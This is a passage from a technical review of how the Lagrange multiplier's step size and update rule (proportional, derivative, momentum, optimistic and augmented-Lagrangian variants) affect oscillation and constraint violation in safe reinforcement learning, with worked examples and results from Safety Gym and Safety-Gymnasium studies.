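On the four-legged robot's goal task, proportional control reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Some of these runs had a high return and a lower total excess than integral control achieved at that return with any K_I in the sweep. This is the paper's strongest result because it shows that tuning K_I alone would not have been enough.

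On all four tasks, proportional control reduced the total excess when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values it made little difference, because the running sum quickly grows as large as the proportional term. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, under a constant violation, the running sum adds as much to λ as the proportional term after ten updates. With K_I = 0.001, this takes 1,000 updates.

On the four-legged robot's button task with K_I = 0.01, cost oscillated under integral control at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

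Four runs per setting is a small sample for tasks this noisy, and the paper plots the sweep but gives no table of values. The paper also promotes proportional control, which is a possible source of bias. But the pattern is consistent across three very different robots and step sizes spanning several powers of ten, so it is unlikely to be the result of chance tuning choices.

### Off-policy agents with a limit near zero

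*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about fast multipliers. It studied tasks where almost any unsafe step is unacceptable. The agents all learn off-policy, and the constraint requires the predicted discounted cost from each state to stay below 0.1.

One study varied the multiplier's learning rate, η_λ, for two methods. The first, tested on a robot with a speed limit, learns a single multiplier λ. The second, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), was tested in a driving simulator and uses a neural network to predict a separate λ for each state. With both methods, λ oscillated and disturbed the learning curves, and higher values of η_λ could make performance much worse, especially for FAC. The study recommends keeping η_λ far below the policy's learning rate, η_θ.

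FAC's default step sizes are 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy, a ratio of 1/30. It also updates its multiplier network once every 12 steps and its policy once every two, so the ratio per step is 1/180.

The default rate did not always work either. On the speed-limit task, a four-legged robot trained with a single λ ended with 27% of its steps unsafe (±14 percentage points), compared with 95% without a constraint and 1% with FAC. Over all of training, only 8% of the single-λ agent's steps were unsafe, so violations must have become more frequent towards the end. That could happen if λ rose too slowly while the robot learned to run faster, or if training ended during an upward swing in violations. On the other five tasks, the same method ended with between 0.03% and 6.3% of steps unsafe.

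A limit near zero also makes the multiplier update lopsided. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the predicted cost can exceed the limit by almost 100 but can never be more than 0.1 below it. If the excess is 1 for 100 updates, λ needs at least 1,000 more updates to come back down under the plain update, even if the predicted cost falls to zero. A high learning rate can therefore push λ far too high early in training and leave it there for a long time. In Safety Gym with a limit of 50, by contrast, cost can fall 50 units below the limit and bring λ down quickly. The lopsided update probably explains part of the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw.

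FAC may be more sensitive because one network produces all its λ values. An update that raises λ in a dangerous state also changes λ in similar states that may be safe.

Zhang and colleagues ran the sensitivity test partly to support their own method, which replaces λ with a fixed penalty. The penalty applies only to the excess over the limit, so any sufficiently large value should lead to the same solution. The learning curves were almost identical once the penalty was large enough, and they suggest values above 5. This method is a reasonable option when the acceptable cost is close to zero, and it avoids having to choose η_λ.

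### Swings in cost and swings in λ

Considering swings in cost separately from swings in λ resolves much of the apparent conflict between the advice to slow the multiplier and the Safety Gym sweep. In that sweep, a faster multiplier reduced oscillation.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose that cost has just reached the limit while λ is still zero, and ignore damping. Then cost peaks at

λ* × √(η_θ/η_λ)

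above the limit, while λ swings between zero and 2λ*. Making η_λ a hundred times larger makes the cost swings ten times smaller and ten times more frequent, but the range of λ stays the same. The earlier run with η_λ = 0.05 comes close to this. The formula gives a cost peak of 7.0 and a highest λ of 1.4, compared with 6.4 and 1.21 in the run.

Raising η_λ can therefore reduce oscillations in cost while λ continues to swing widely, as happened at K_I = 0.1 in the Safety Gym sweep. An engineer who looks only at cost would prefer the fast multiplier, even though they would reject it if they looked only at λ.

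The effect of raising the multiplier step size also depends on whether cost is already oscillating. Raising η_λ past the boundary introduces oscillation. In the Safety Gym runs, cost already oscillated at low K_I, so raising K_I could only change the size and frequency of the oscillations.

The effect of a higher η_λ also depends on measurement lag, because the damping lost to lag grows with η_λ. In the Safety Gym sweep, the lag was about four policy updates, but an off-policy agent can easily have a lag of hundreds. Lowering η_λ is usually safer for such an agent.

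Plotting λ next to cost helps distinguish these cases. If both swing slowly over hundreds of updates and the lag is short, a larger η_λ or a proportional term should reduce the cost swings. If λ jumps between zero and a high value within a few updates, η_λ is too large for the noise or the lag.

### Changing the speed of a different component

The classical proofs order all the learned components by speed, so an experiment can also test the ordering by changing the speed of a component other than λ. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method that has four speeds. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, a reachability estimator, and the multiplier.

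The reachability estimator predicts p, the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state at some point in the future. Training then gives reward a weight of 1 − p and cost a weight of λ(1 − p) + p. In a state where violations are almost certain, the agent concentrates on reducing them and stops pursuing reward. Dividing one weight by the other gives the effective price of cost in that state:

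λ + p/(1 − p)

With λ = 1, the price is about 1.1 when p is 0.1, and 10 when p is 0.9.

Ganai and colleagues trained the estimator both faster and slower than their convergence proof prescribes. Both changes produced overly cautious agents that earned little reward, which the multiplier formula helps to explain.

The estimator is supposed to describe what a very safe policy could achieve, but a fast estimator tracks the current policy, which may still be unsafe. It therefore predicts a high p even in states where a better policy would avoid violations, and this raises the second part of the price.

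A slow estimator raises the first part. This method allows no cost at all, so its multiplier update has no limit to subtract:

change in λ ∝ predicted cost × (1 − p)

Since cost is never negative, λ can only rise. A p close to 1 slows the rise in states where violations are unavoidable, but a slow estimator takes a long time to identify those states. Ganai and colleagues suggest that λ may become very large in the meantime, which makes reward difficult to learn. As with measurement lag, λ keeps accumulating an outdated signal.

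This experiment supports the prescribed order only weakly. The researchers had chosen the middle rate for their main experiments, and any well-chosen rate should beat a much higher and a much lower one. A stronger test would also change the multiplier's rate, or change every rate together while keeping their order.

### Update rules compared at one setting each

Spoor and colleagues produced by far the largest body of data discussed here, 2,480 runs, but they did not vary the step size. Their paper, revised in March 2026, compares a fixed λ, a gradient-updated λ and a λ with proportional and integral terms (PI). They tested each of the two learned multipliers at only one setting.

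The eight tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an extended version of Safety Gym. In four tasks, a Point robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, simulated walkers and runners move forward as fast as they can under a speed constraint. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots, so costs and returns are not directly comparable with those in the older sweep.

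Each task had two cost limits, which gives 16 comparisons. In each one, Spoor and colleagues counted a method as the winner if it had the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit.

| | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PI update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Limits met on average | 9 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

No method met the limit in the remaining comparison. The winning method often differed between the two limits for the same task, and Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best.

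The pass mark makes this result look more erratic than it is. On Button with a limit of 25, the PI update won with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 across ten seeds, so several of its runs probably exceeded the limit. On Goal with the same limit, the gradient update failed with an average of 25.52 and a standard deviation of only 0.56. Many engineers would prefer the Goal result. Spoor and colleagues ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the one that matters, to allow for this variation.

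The two learned multipliers also differed greatly in speed. The gradient update had a learning rate of 0.035, while the PI update used K_P = K_I = 0.0001. A violation of 10 units raises λ by 0.35 under plain gradient ascent, or by 0.035 if it is the first update under Adam. The same violation raises λ by 0.001 through the PI update's running sum. The proportional term adds another 0.001, only as much as one more update of the running sum would, so it could provide little damping. By comparison, K_P was at least 250 times K_I in the Safety Gym sweep when K_I was 0.001.

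In effect, the comparison was between a fairly fast multiplier and a very slow one. The results on the navigation tasks with a limit of 10 fit this description:

| Task | Gradient update: return, cost | PI update: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.43, 9.61 | 41.30, 4.10 |
| Goal | 6.62, 9.06 | 22.34, 27.47 |
| Button | 0.47, 7.78 | 3.83, 15.56 |
| Push | 0.59, 8.88 | 1.98, 10.68 |

The gradient update met the limit on all four tasks, but the PI update met it only on Circle. On Goal, the PI agent was still more than 17 units over the limit at the end of training, so its λ must still have been rising. Raising λ by 1 at that K_I takes 10,000 units of accumulated violation, an average of almost 6 units per update over the run's 1,750 updates.

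The slow multiplier had some advantages. Both learned multipliers met the limit in six of the 16 comparisons, and the PI update earned more reward in four of those. This would fit the finding that fast multipliers lose reward, but six comparisons with large variation between seeds are not enough to establish it. These results are weak evidence about proportional control, because a fair test would require a much larger K_P.

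### The same step size at different cost limits

The return-cost curves from Spoor and colleagues are more useful for choosing η_λ than their comparison of update rules. The slope of the curve at the cost limit, which is λ*, and the curvature can both change greatly between two limits on the same task.

For Walker, a two-legged robot with a speed constraint, average return rises by about 23 for each extra unit of cost between costs of about 3 and 23. Between the results for cost limits of 25 and 400, it rises by about 0.8 per unit under the gradient update and 2.5 under the PI update. By this rough estimate, without gradient rescaling, λ would have to be ten to thirty times higher under a very tight limit than under a loose one.

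To see what this does to training, replace the reward curve in the one-dimensional example with one that levels off:

J_R(x) = −16 × exp(−(x − 10)/20)

Reward rises steeply with cost at first and then hardly at all. The table uses the formulas for small changes around each limit, with η_θ = 5.

| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 | Limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ* | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Curvature a | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
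| Oscillation begins at η_λ | 0.0020 | 0.00045 | 0.000005 |
| Damping ratio at η_λ = 0.0005 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Least violation needed to raise λ from 0 to λ*, at η_λ = 0.0005 | 1,600 | 760 | 80 |

At η_λ = 0.0005 and a limit of 10, the agent does not oscillate, but λ becomes high enough only after a large total violation. With a limit of 70, λ can reach λ* after little violation, but cost and λ oscillate, and the swings take about 140 updates to halve. The task and program are the same in both cases, so an η_λ tuned at one limit may be a poor choice at another. The Safety Gym sweep used only one limit per task, so its best K_I values may not apply at other limits.

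Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at limits on both the steep and flat parts of the curve, such as 5 and 400 for Walker. A sweep over η_λ should also include limits from both parts.

The curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best achievable frontier is concave, so either training must have missed better policies or the smoothing distorted the curve. If the policy really encounters such a bend, the swings could grow at any step-size ratio, as in the earlier example with negative curvature. With a cost limit of 400, the two learned multipliers gave average costs of 358 and 347 over the last 5% of training, but these averages would hide any swings.

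With loose limits, learning the multiplier also made the cost more consistent across seeds. At a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost across seeds on the four speed-constrained tasks was between 199 and 428 with a fixed λ, between 35 and 191 with the gradient update, and between 25 and 132 with the PI update. Loose limits fall on a nearly straight part of the curve, where many different costs are almost equally good at the same λ, so small differences between runs can lead to very different policies if λ is fixed. The two updates reduce this variation because they keep changing λ until the average cost is close to the limit.

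## Update rules that tolerate a faster multiplier

In the Safety Gym sweep, adding a term for the current violation steadied the cost at step sizes where the ordinary multiplier update oscillated. This works because, in the oscillator equation, the extra term damps the swings in the same way as curvature in the reward. Most other rules for handling a fast multiplier also add damping, and each introduces at least one new parameter to tune.

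### Proportional control as added curvature

Write g for the violation, J_C − d. In continuous time, a proportional-integral (PI) multiplier, with gain K_P on the current violation, changes at the rate

λ′ = η_λ g + K_P g′

The policy moves at the rate θ′ = η_θ(∇J_R − λ∇g). Differentiating this gives

θ″ = −η_θHθ′ − η_θλ′∇g

where H is again minus the Hessian of the Lagrangian. By the chain rule, g′ equals ∇gᵀθ′. Substituting for λ′ then gives the equation that Stooke and colleagues derived, here with the policy step size put in:

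θ″ + η_θ(H + K_P∇g∇gᵀ)θ′ + η_θη_λ g∇g = 0

The only new term is K_P∇g∇gᵀ, which is added to H in the damping. For a movement v of the policy parameters, it contributes K_P(∇g·v)², which is never negative, so it damps every movement that changes the cost and has no effect on the others. Extra damping is unnecessary for those others at a constrained optimum, because if the Lagrangian curved upwards along a direction of constant cost, the policy could earn more reward at the same cost and would not be at an optimum.

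In the one-dimensional example, the equation becomes

e″ + η_θ(a + K_P)e′ + η_θη_λe = 0

so K_P simply adds to the curvature a. Oscillation now begins at η_λ = η_θ(a + K_P)²/4. With K_P = 0.04, that is 0.0045 instead of 0.0005, and the least violation needed to raise λ from zero to 0.7 falls from 1,400 units to about 156.

The next table repeats the earlier run with the fast multiplier, η_λ = 0.005, with and without this term.

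| | No lag, K_P = 0 | No lag, K_P = 0.04 | Lag of 4, K_P = 0 | Lag of 4, K_P = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peak above the limit | 14.9 | 8.7 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Dip below the limit | 5.1 | none | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| Highest λ (λ* is 0.7) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.37 | 1.11 |

Without lag, the cost stays within one unit of the limit after 29 updates instead of 56. Its total excess is 140 units, the smallest possible at this η_λ. The proportional term cannot reduce that minimum, because it contributes nothing to λ once the violation is zero, but it makes a larger η_λ usable.

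The damping no longer depends entirely on the task. On a nearly straight frontier, a is close to zero and K_P supplies almost all of the damping. If a is −0.01, a K_P above 0.01 makes growing swings shrink, which no reduction in η_λ could do.

K_P can also be too large. In the example, a K_P above about 0.38 makes each policy step overcorrect, so cost jumps from one side of its limit to the other. Noise usually becomes a problem at a lower K_P. If each cost estimate has a standard deviation of 10, K_P = 0.04 adds random changes of about 0.4 to λ at every update, compared with 0.05 from the integral term. The cost wanders by about 3.5 units either way, but a multiplier that fluctuates this much can interfere with learning the reward.

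Sohrabi and colleagues therefore apply the proportional term to an exponentially smoothed violation in their controller, νPI. The smoothing coefficient, ν, is a second new parameter. They tested it on a classifier that had to give positive predictions at equal rates to different groups of people. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified noise and the multipliers were unstable. With ν = 0.99, they settled faster than under plain gradient ascent. Smoothing also makes the proportional term react later.

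### What derivative control anticipates

A derivative term adds K_D times the rate at which the violation is changing per update. It can respond to a rising cost before the violation is large and partly correct for measurement lag. If the estimate is four updates old, adding four times the rate of change removes the error, as long as the trend continues. A proportional term with K_P = 0.04 would therefore need K_D = 0.16.

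In the one-dimensional example without lag, the derivative term acts like extra mass:

(1 + η_θK_D)e″ + η_θ(a + K_P)e′ + η_θη_λe = 0

Derivative control slows changes in the constraint cost. The cost's first climb is slower, but its later swings also take longer to die out, so derivative control is not a substitute for proportional control.

With many policy parameters, the method also produces a force proportional to θ′ᵀ∇²gθ′, which measures how the cost curves along the policy's path. If the cost is rising at an increasing rate, this force pushes it down in advance. Stooke and colleagues call the method predictive for this reason, but warn that it may be prone to instability.

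Noise is the practical obstacle. The difference between two independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 10, has a standard deviation of about 14, while the real change in the example is never more than 3.5 per update. With K_D = 0.16, noise alone would move λ by about 2.3, more than three times λ*. Smoothing the differences helps, but it brings back some of the lag that the term is meant to correct.

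Neither the proportional nor the derivative term can replace the integral term. With proportional control alone, cost settles where K_P times the violation balances the reward's remaining incentive to raise cost, which leaves a violation of λ*/(a + K_P). This is 11.7 units for K_P = 0.04 and still 1.75 units at the stability limit of K_P = 0.38. Adding a derivative term doesn't remove the violation, because the term is zero once cost stops changing.

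### Momentum in the wrong direction

Momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient methods, so it is natural to try it on the multiplier. The update keeps a fading sum of past violations:

m ← βm + αg

λ ← λ + m

Sohrabi and colleagues prove that this is a special case of their controller, with an integral gain of α/(1 − β) and a proportional gain of −αβ/(1 − β)². When momentum is positive, the proportional gain is negative, so it removes damping.

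With α = 0.0005 and β = 0.9, the integral gain is 0.005 and the proportional gain is −0.045. In the one-dimensional example, the negative proportional gain more than cancels the curvature of 0.02. This agrees with the earlier analysis of lag, in which the nine-update delay from β = 0.9 reduces damping by 0.005 × 9 = 0.045. Nesterov momentum is hardly better, with a proportional gain of about −0.04.

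Suppose the violation has just fallen from 12 to 10. A PI multiplier with η_λ = 0.005 and K_P = 0.04 changes by 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so it starts to fall while cost is still above the limit. The plain update would raise λ by 0.05. Momentum would raise it by more if the earlier violations were larger still, just when λ should be slowing down. Adam's default momentum coefficient is 0.9, so an engineer who updates λ with Adam should consider setting it to zero.

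Negative momentum adds a proportional term with the right sign, but the term is too weak. With β between −1 and 0, the proportional gain is less than half the integral gain. At an integral gain of 0.005, the proportional term adds less than 0.0025 to a curvature of 0.02.

Sohrabi and colleagues compared these rules on image classifiers in which each of several layers could keep at most 30% of its connections. Plain gradient ascent left the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit. With momentum of 0.3 the range was 2.3 to 26.3 points, and with momentum of −0.5 it was 7.9 to 26.5. The PI controller kept every layer between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it. Test accuracy was 86.2% with the PI controller and 84.1% with gradient ascent.

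In a simpler classification problem, a larger proportional gain also widened the range of integral gains that converged, which is direct evidence that proportional control tolerates a faster multiplier. The paper suggests choosing a large K_P first, then searching over integral gains near a step size that suits gradient ascent. However, none of these experiments involved reinforcement learning. Their constraints were much less noisy than the average cost of a few episodes, so a large K_P is riskier for a robot.

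### Optimism and the quadratic penalty

Optimistic updates treat the latest change in the violation as a forecast of the next one:

λ ← λ + η_λ g_k + ω(g_k − g_{k−1})

Here g_k is the violation at update k. As the updates add up, the earlier differences cancel and leave ω times the current violation. Optimism in λ is therefore PI control with K_P = ω, apart from the starting value and the projection at zero. The original optimistic method sets ω equal to η_λ. At η_λ = 0.005, this would raise the damping in the example by only a quarter, so more damping requires making ω a separate parameter.

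An older remedy changes the policy's objective instead of the multiplier update. The augmented Lagrangian subtracts a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², from the ordinary Lagrangian. The policy gradient becomes

∇J_R − (λ + cg)∇J_C

The weight on cost is again a running sum of violations plus a multiple of the current violation. For a cost limit, the program sets this weight to zero when it would be negative, so the penalty does not push a compliant policy's cost back up to the limit.

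The damping matrix for this method is H + c∇g∇gᵀ + cg∇²g. The last term can reduce damping, for example when cost is above the limit and curves downwards, and Stooke and colleagues count this against the penalty method. But this is only a difference in notation, because H in the PI equation contains the whole multiplier, including K_P g, and so already includes the same curvature term.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that, for an equality constraint, the two methods produce the same policy parameters at every step if ω = c and the starting multipliers match. This remains true if Adam or another first-order optimizer updates the policy. For an upper limit, the two methods apply the projection at different points, so their runs can differ. They still converge locally to the same solutions if λ* is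 positive whenever the constraint is active.

The equivalence gives PI control some of the theory it lacked. With a large enough ω and small enough steps, every well-behaved local optimum of the constrained problem becomes a stable resting point, including optima where the ordinary updates would oscillate more and more widely. Raising ω above a finite threshold also removes oscillation near the solution. The threshold depends on the solution, so nobody knows it in advance, and an ω that is too large makes the problem ill-conditioned. The policy then responds much more strongly to the constraint than to anything else, so it needs smaller steps.

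This guarantee covers one policy step per multiplier update, whereas PPO takes many. From the second step onwards, a PI multiplier still includes the old violation, while a true penalty changes as the policy moves. In the one-dimensional example, if the policy settles fully between multiplier updates and η_λ is 0.005, PI control becomes unstable once K_P exceeds 0.0175, but a quadratic penalty is stable for any positive c.

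Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when the policy takes several steps per multiplier update. This helps only if the program re-estimates the violation between policy steps. Computing the penalty once per batch and then freezing it gives PI control again. However, PI control worked well in the Safety Gym experiments with eight gradient steps per update. PPO's limit on policy changes probably helps, since it stops the policy from settling fully.

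### Augmented Lagrangians for constrained decision processes

The classical augmented Lagrangian method trains the policy almost to completion before each change in λ. The change can be large, despite what looks like extreme timescale separation. In the example, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a multiplier step of 0.05, each multiplier update leaves 58% of the error in λ. Without the penalty, the same step with a fully settled policy would overshoot and multiply the size of the error by 1.5 each time.

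*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to reinforcement learning. The multiplier step is always half the penalty coefficient, so it needs no separate tuning. If the policy is far inside the limit, the update halves λ instead of subtracting the full margin, which prevents λ from suddenly collapsing. However, the user must choose how accurately to train the policy before each multiplier update.

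They prove that the final policy, not just the average over the run, comes within ε of the best compliant reward and of the cost limit after a number of multiplier updates proportional to ε⁻². At update t, the allowed training error shrinks as 1/t², so the work for that update grows as t². Over T updates the total work grows as T³, so the number of policy-gradient evaluations is proportional to ε⁻⁶, and halving the error takes 64 times as much computation.

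The full guarantee covers lookup tables and log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes an episode can start in any state, a condition few robot tasks meet, and the guarantee weakens quickly if some starting states are very unlikely. For log-linear policies, the features must also represent the intermediate policies almost perfectly.

In Constrained Cliff World, a small test problem, the method converged smoothly while an ordinary policy-multiplier method oscillated. On the robot tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, Lu and colleagues report performance comparable to CPO and to PPO with a learned multiplier. These results are respectable for a method with a guarantee in simpler settings, but they don't show that the penalty improves on a well-tuned multiplier in practice.

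*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to a harder case, in which every state has its own multiplier. Its method, ALaM, produces these multipliers with a neural network, as Feasible Actor-Critic does. Under gradient ascent, the change in λ at a given state depends on the network's current weights, so the configured step size predicts that change poorly.

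ALaM instead computes a target for each state, equal to λ plus the penalty coefficient times the predicted violation, or zero if that sum is negative. It then trains the network to match these targets, as in supervised learning. The penalty coefficient grows by 1% whenever the average violation is too large, up to 5.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods they compared. SAC with a single PID-controlled multiplier also oscillated less than the plain version, but often earned less reward. When they kept ALaM's penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent instead of matching targets, oscillation increased and both reward and safety got worse. Matching targets therefore helped, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of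 the penalty.

ALaM also relies on timescale separation. The multiplier network's learning rate is a tenth of the policy's, and the network takes five gradient steps for every 200 policy steps, for a nominal ratio of 1/400. An engineer must choose this schedule as well as the penalty's growth rate and maximum. The convergence proof assumes exact policy optimization, a multiplier network that matches its targets perfectly, and reward and safety functions with convenient curvature in the policy. Zhang and colleagues say they need the curvature assumption to guarantee a global solution, but deep reinforcement learning does not generally satisfy it.

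### One timescale for both updates

Ding and colleagues object that the usual guarantees are asymptotic or cover only averages, and that two-timescale methods are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune. They propose two algorithms that update the policy and λ together, with the same constant step size η, and prove that the final policy is nearly optimal.

The regularized algorithm adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for λ, both with strength τ. The multiplier update becomes

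λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η × violation

with a projection that keeps λ between zero and a cap. This is a leaky integral, in which old violations gradually fade. The entropy bonus gives the policy a smooth response, as it did in the two-action example.

The ordinary Lagrangian can have many solutions, or a single one that the updates circle without reaching. The regularized version has exactly one. Ding and colleagues show that the combined distance of the policy and λ from that solution is multiplied by about exp(−ητ) at each update, down to a floor proportional to η/τ. The regularization prevents the circling and makes the last policy useful on its own.

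Regularization also moves the solution. A leaky multiplier stops changing when the violation equals τλ, not zero. In the one-dimensional example with τ = 1, the leak alone would leave the cost about 0.7 above the limit. Lowering the limit slightly can compensate, and Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin gives a final policy with no violation. However, the margin is another parameter to choose, and the entropy bonus still reduces the reward somewhat.

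With τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴, the error falls to ε in about ε⁻⁶ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore requires steps 16 times smaller and 64 times as many updates. The multiplier moves faster than the policy, but both move slowly, so this rate is no reason to expect a shorter period of constraint violation early in training.

Their optimistic algorithm avoids the regularization bias. At each update, it first takes a provisional step in the policy and λ using the previous gradients, then computes new gradients at the provisional point and uses them for the real step. Unlike PI control, it applies this forecast to both the policy and the multiplier. The distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per update, so each further halving of the error takes far fewer updates than under the regularized method.

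The guarantee requires exact values for every state and action, a positive starting probability for every state, and optimal policies that all visit the states equally often. Lu and colleagues also point out that the rate depends on problem-specific constants that can be unbounded. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted step size is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Ding and colleagues used steps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in their experiments, and the largest converged fastest. The theorem would not allow a step of 0.2 for any discount factor when there are two or more actions, so it is far too cautious to guide tuning.

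In the main comparison, every method used a step size of 0.1. An ordinary policy-multiplier method kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. The regularized algorithm oscillated at first, then settled slightly below the best reward, while the optimistic algorithm reached the best reward with almost no oscillation. A PID multiplier was as steady as the optimistic algorithm but earned much less reward. This is weak evidence against PID control, since a shared step size on one small problem may not suit it.

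A version of the regularized algorithm for log-linear policies solves a regression problem at every policy update and needs very small approximation errors. It performed poorly when Lu and colleagues tested it on Constrained Cliff World with 60 features. PPO with an ordinary learned multiplier, which has no comparable guarantee, did about as well as their augmented Lagrangian method.
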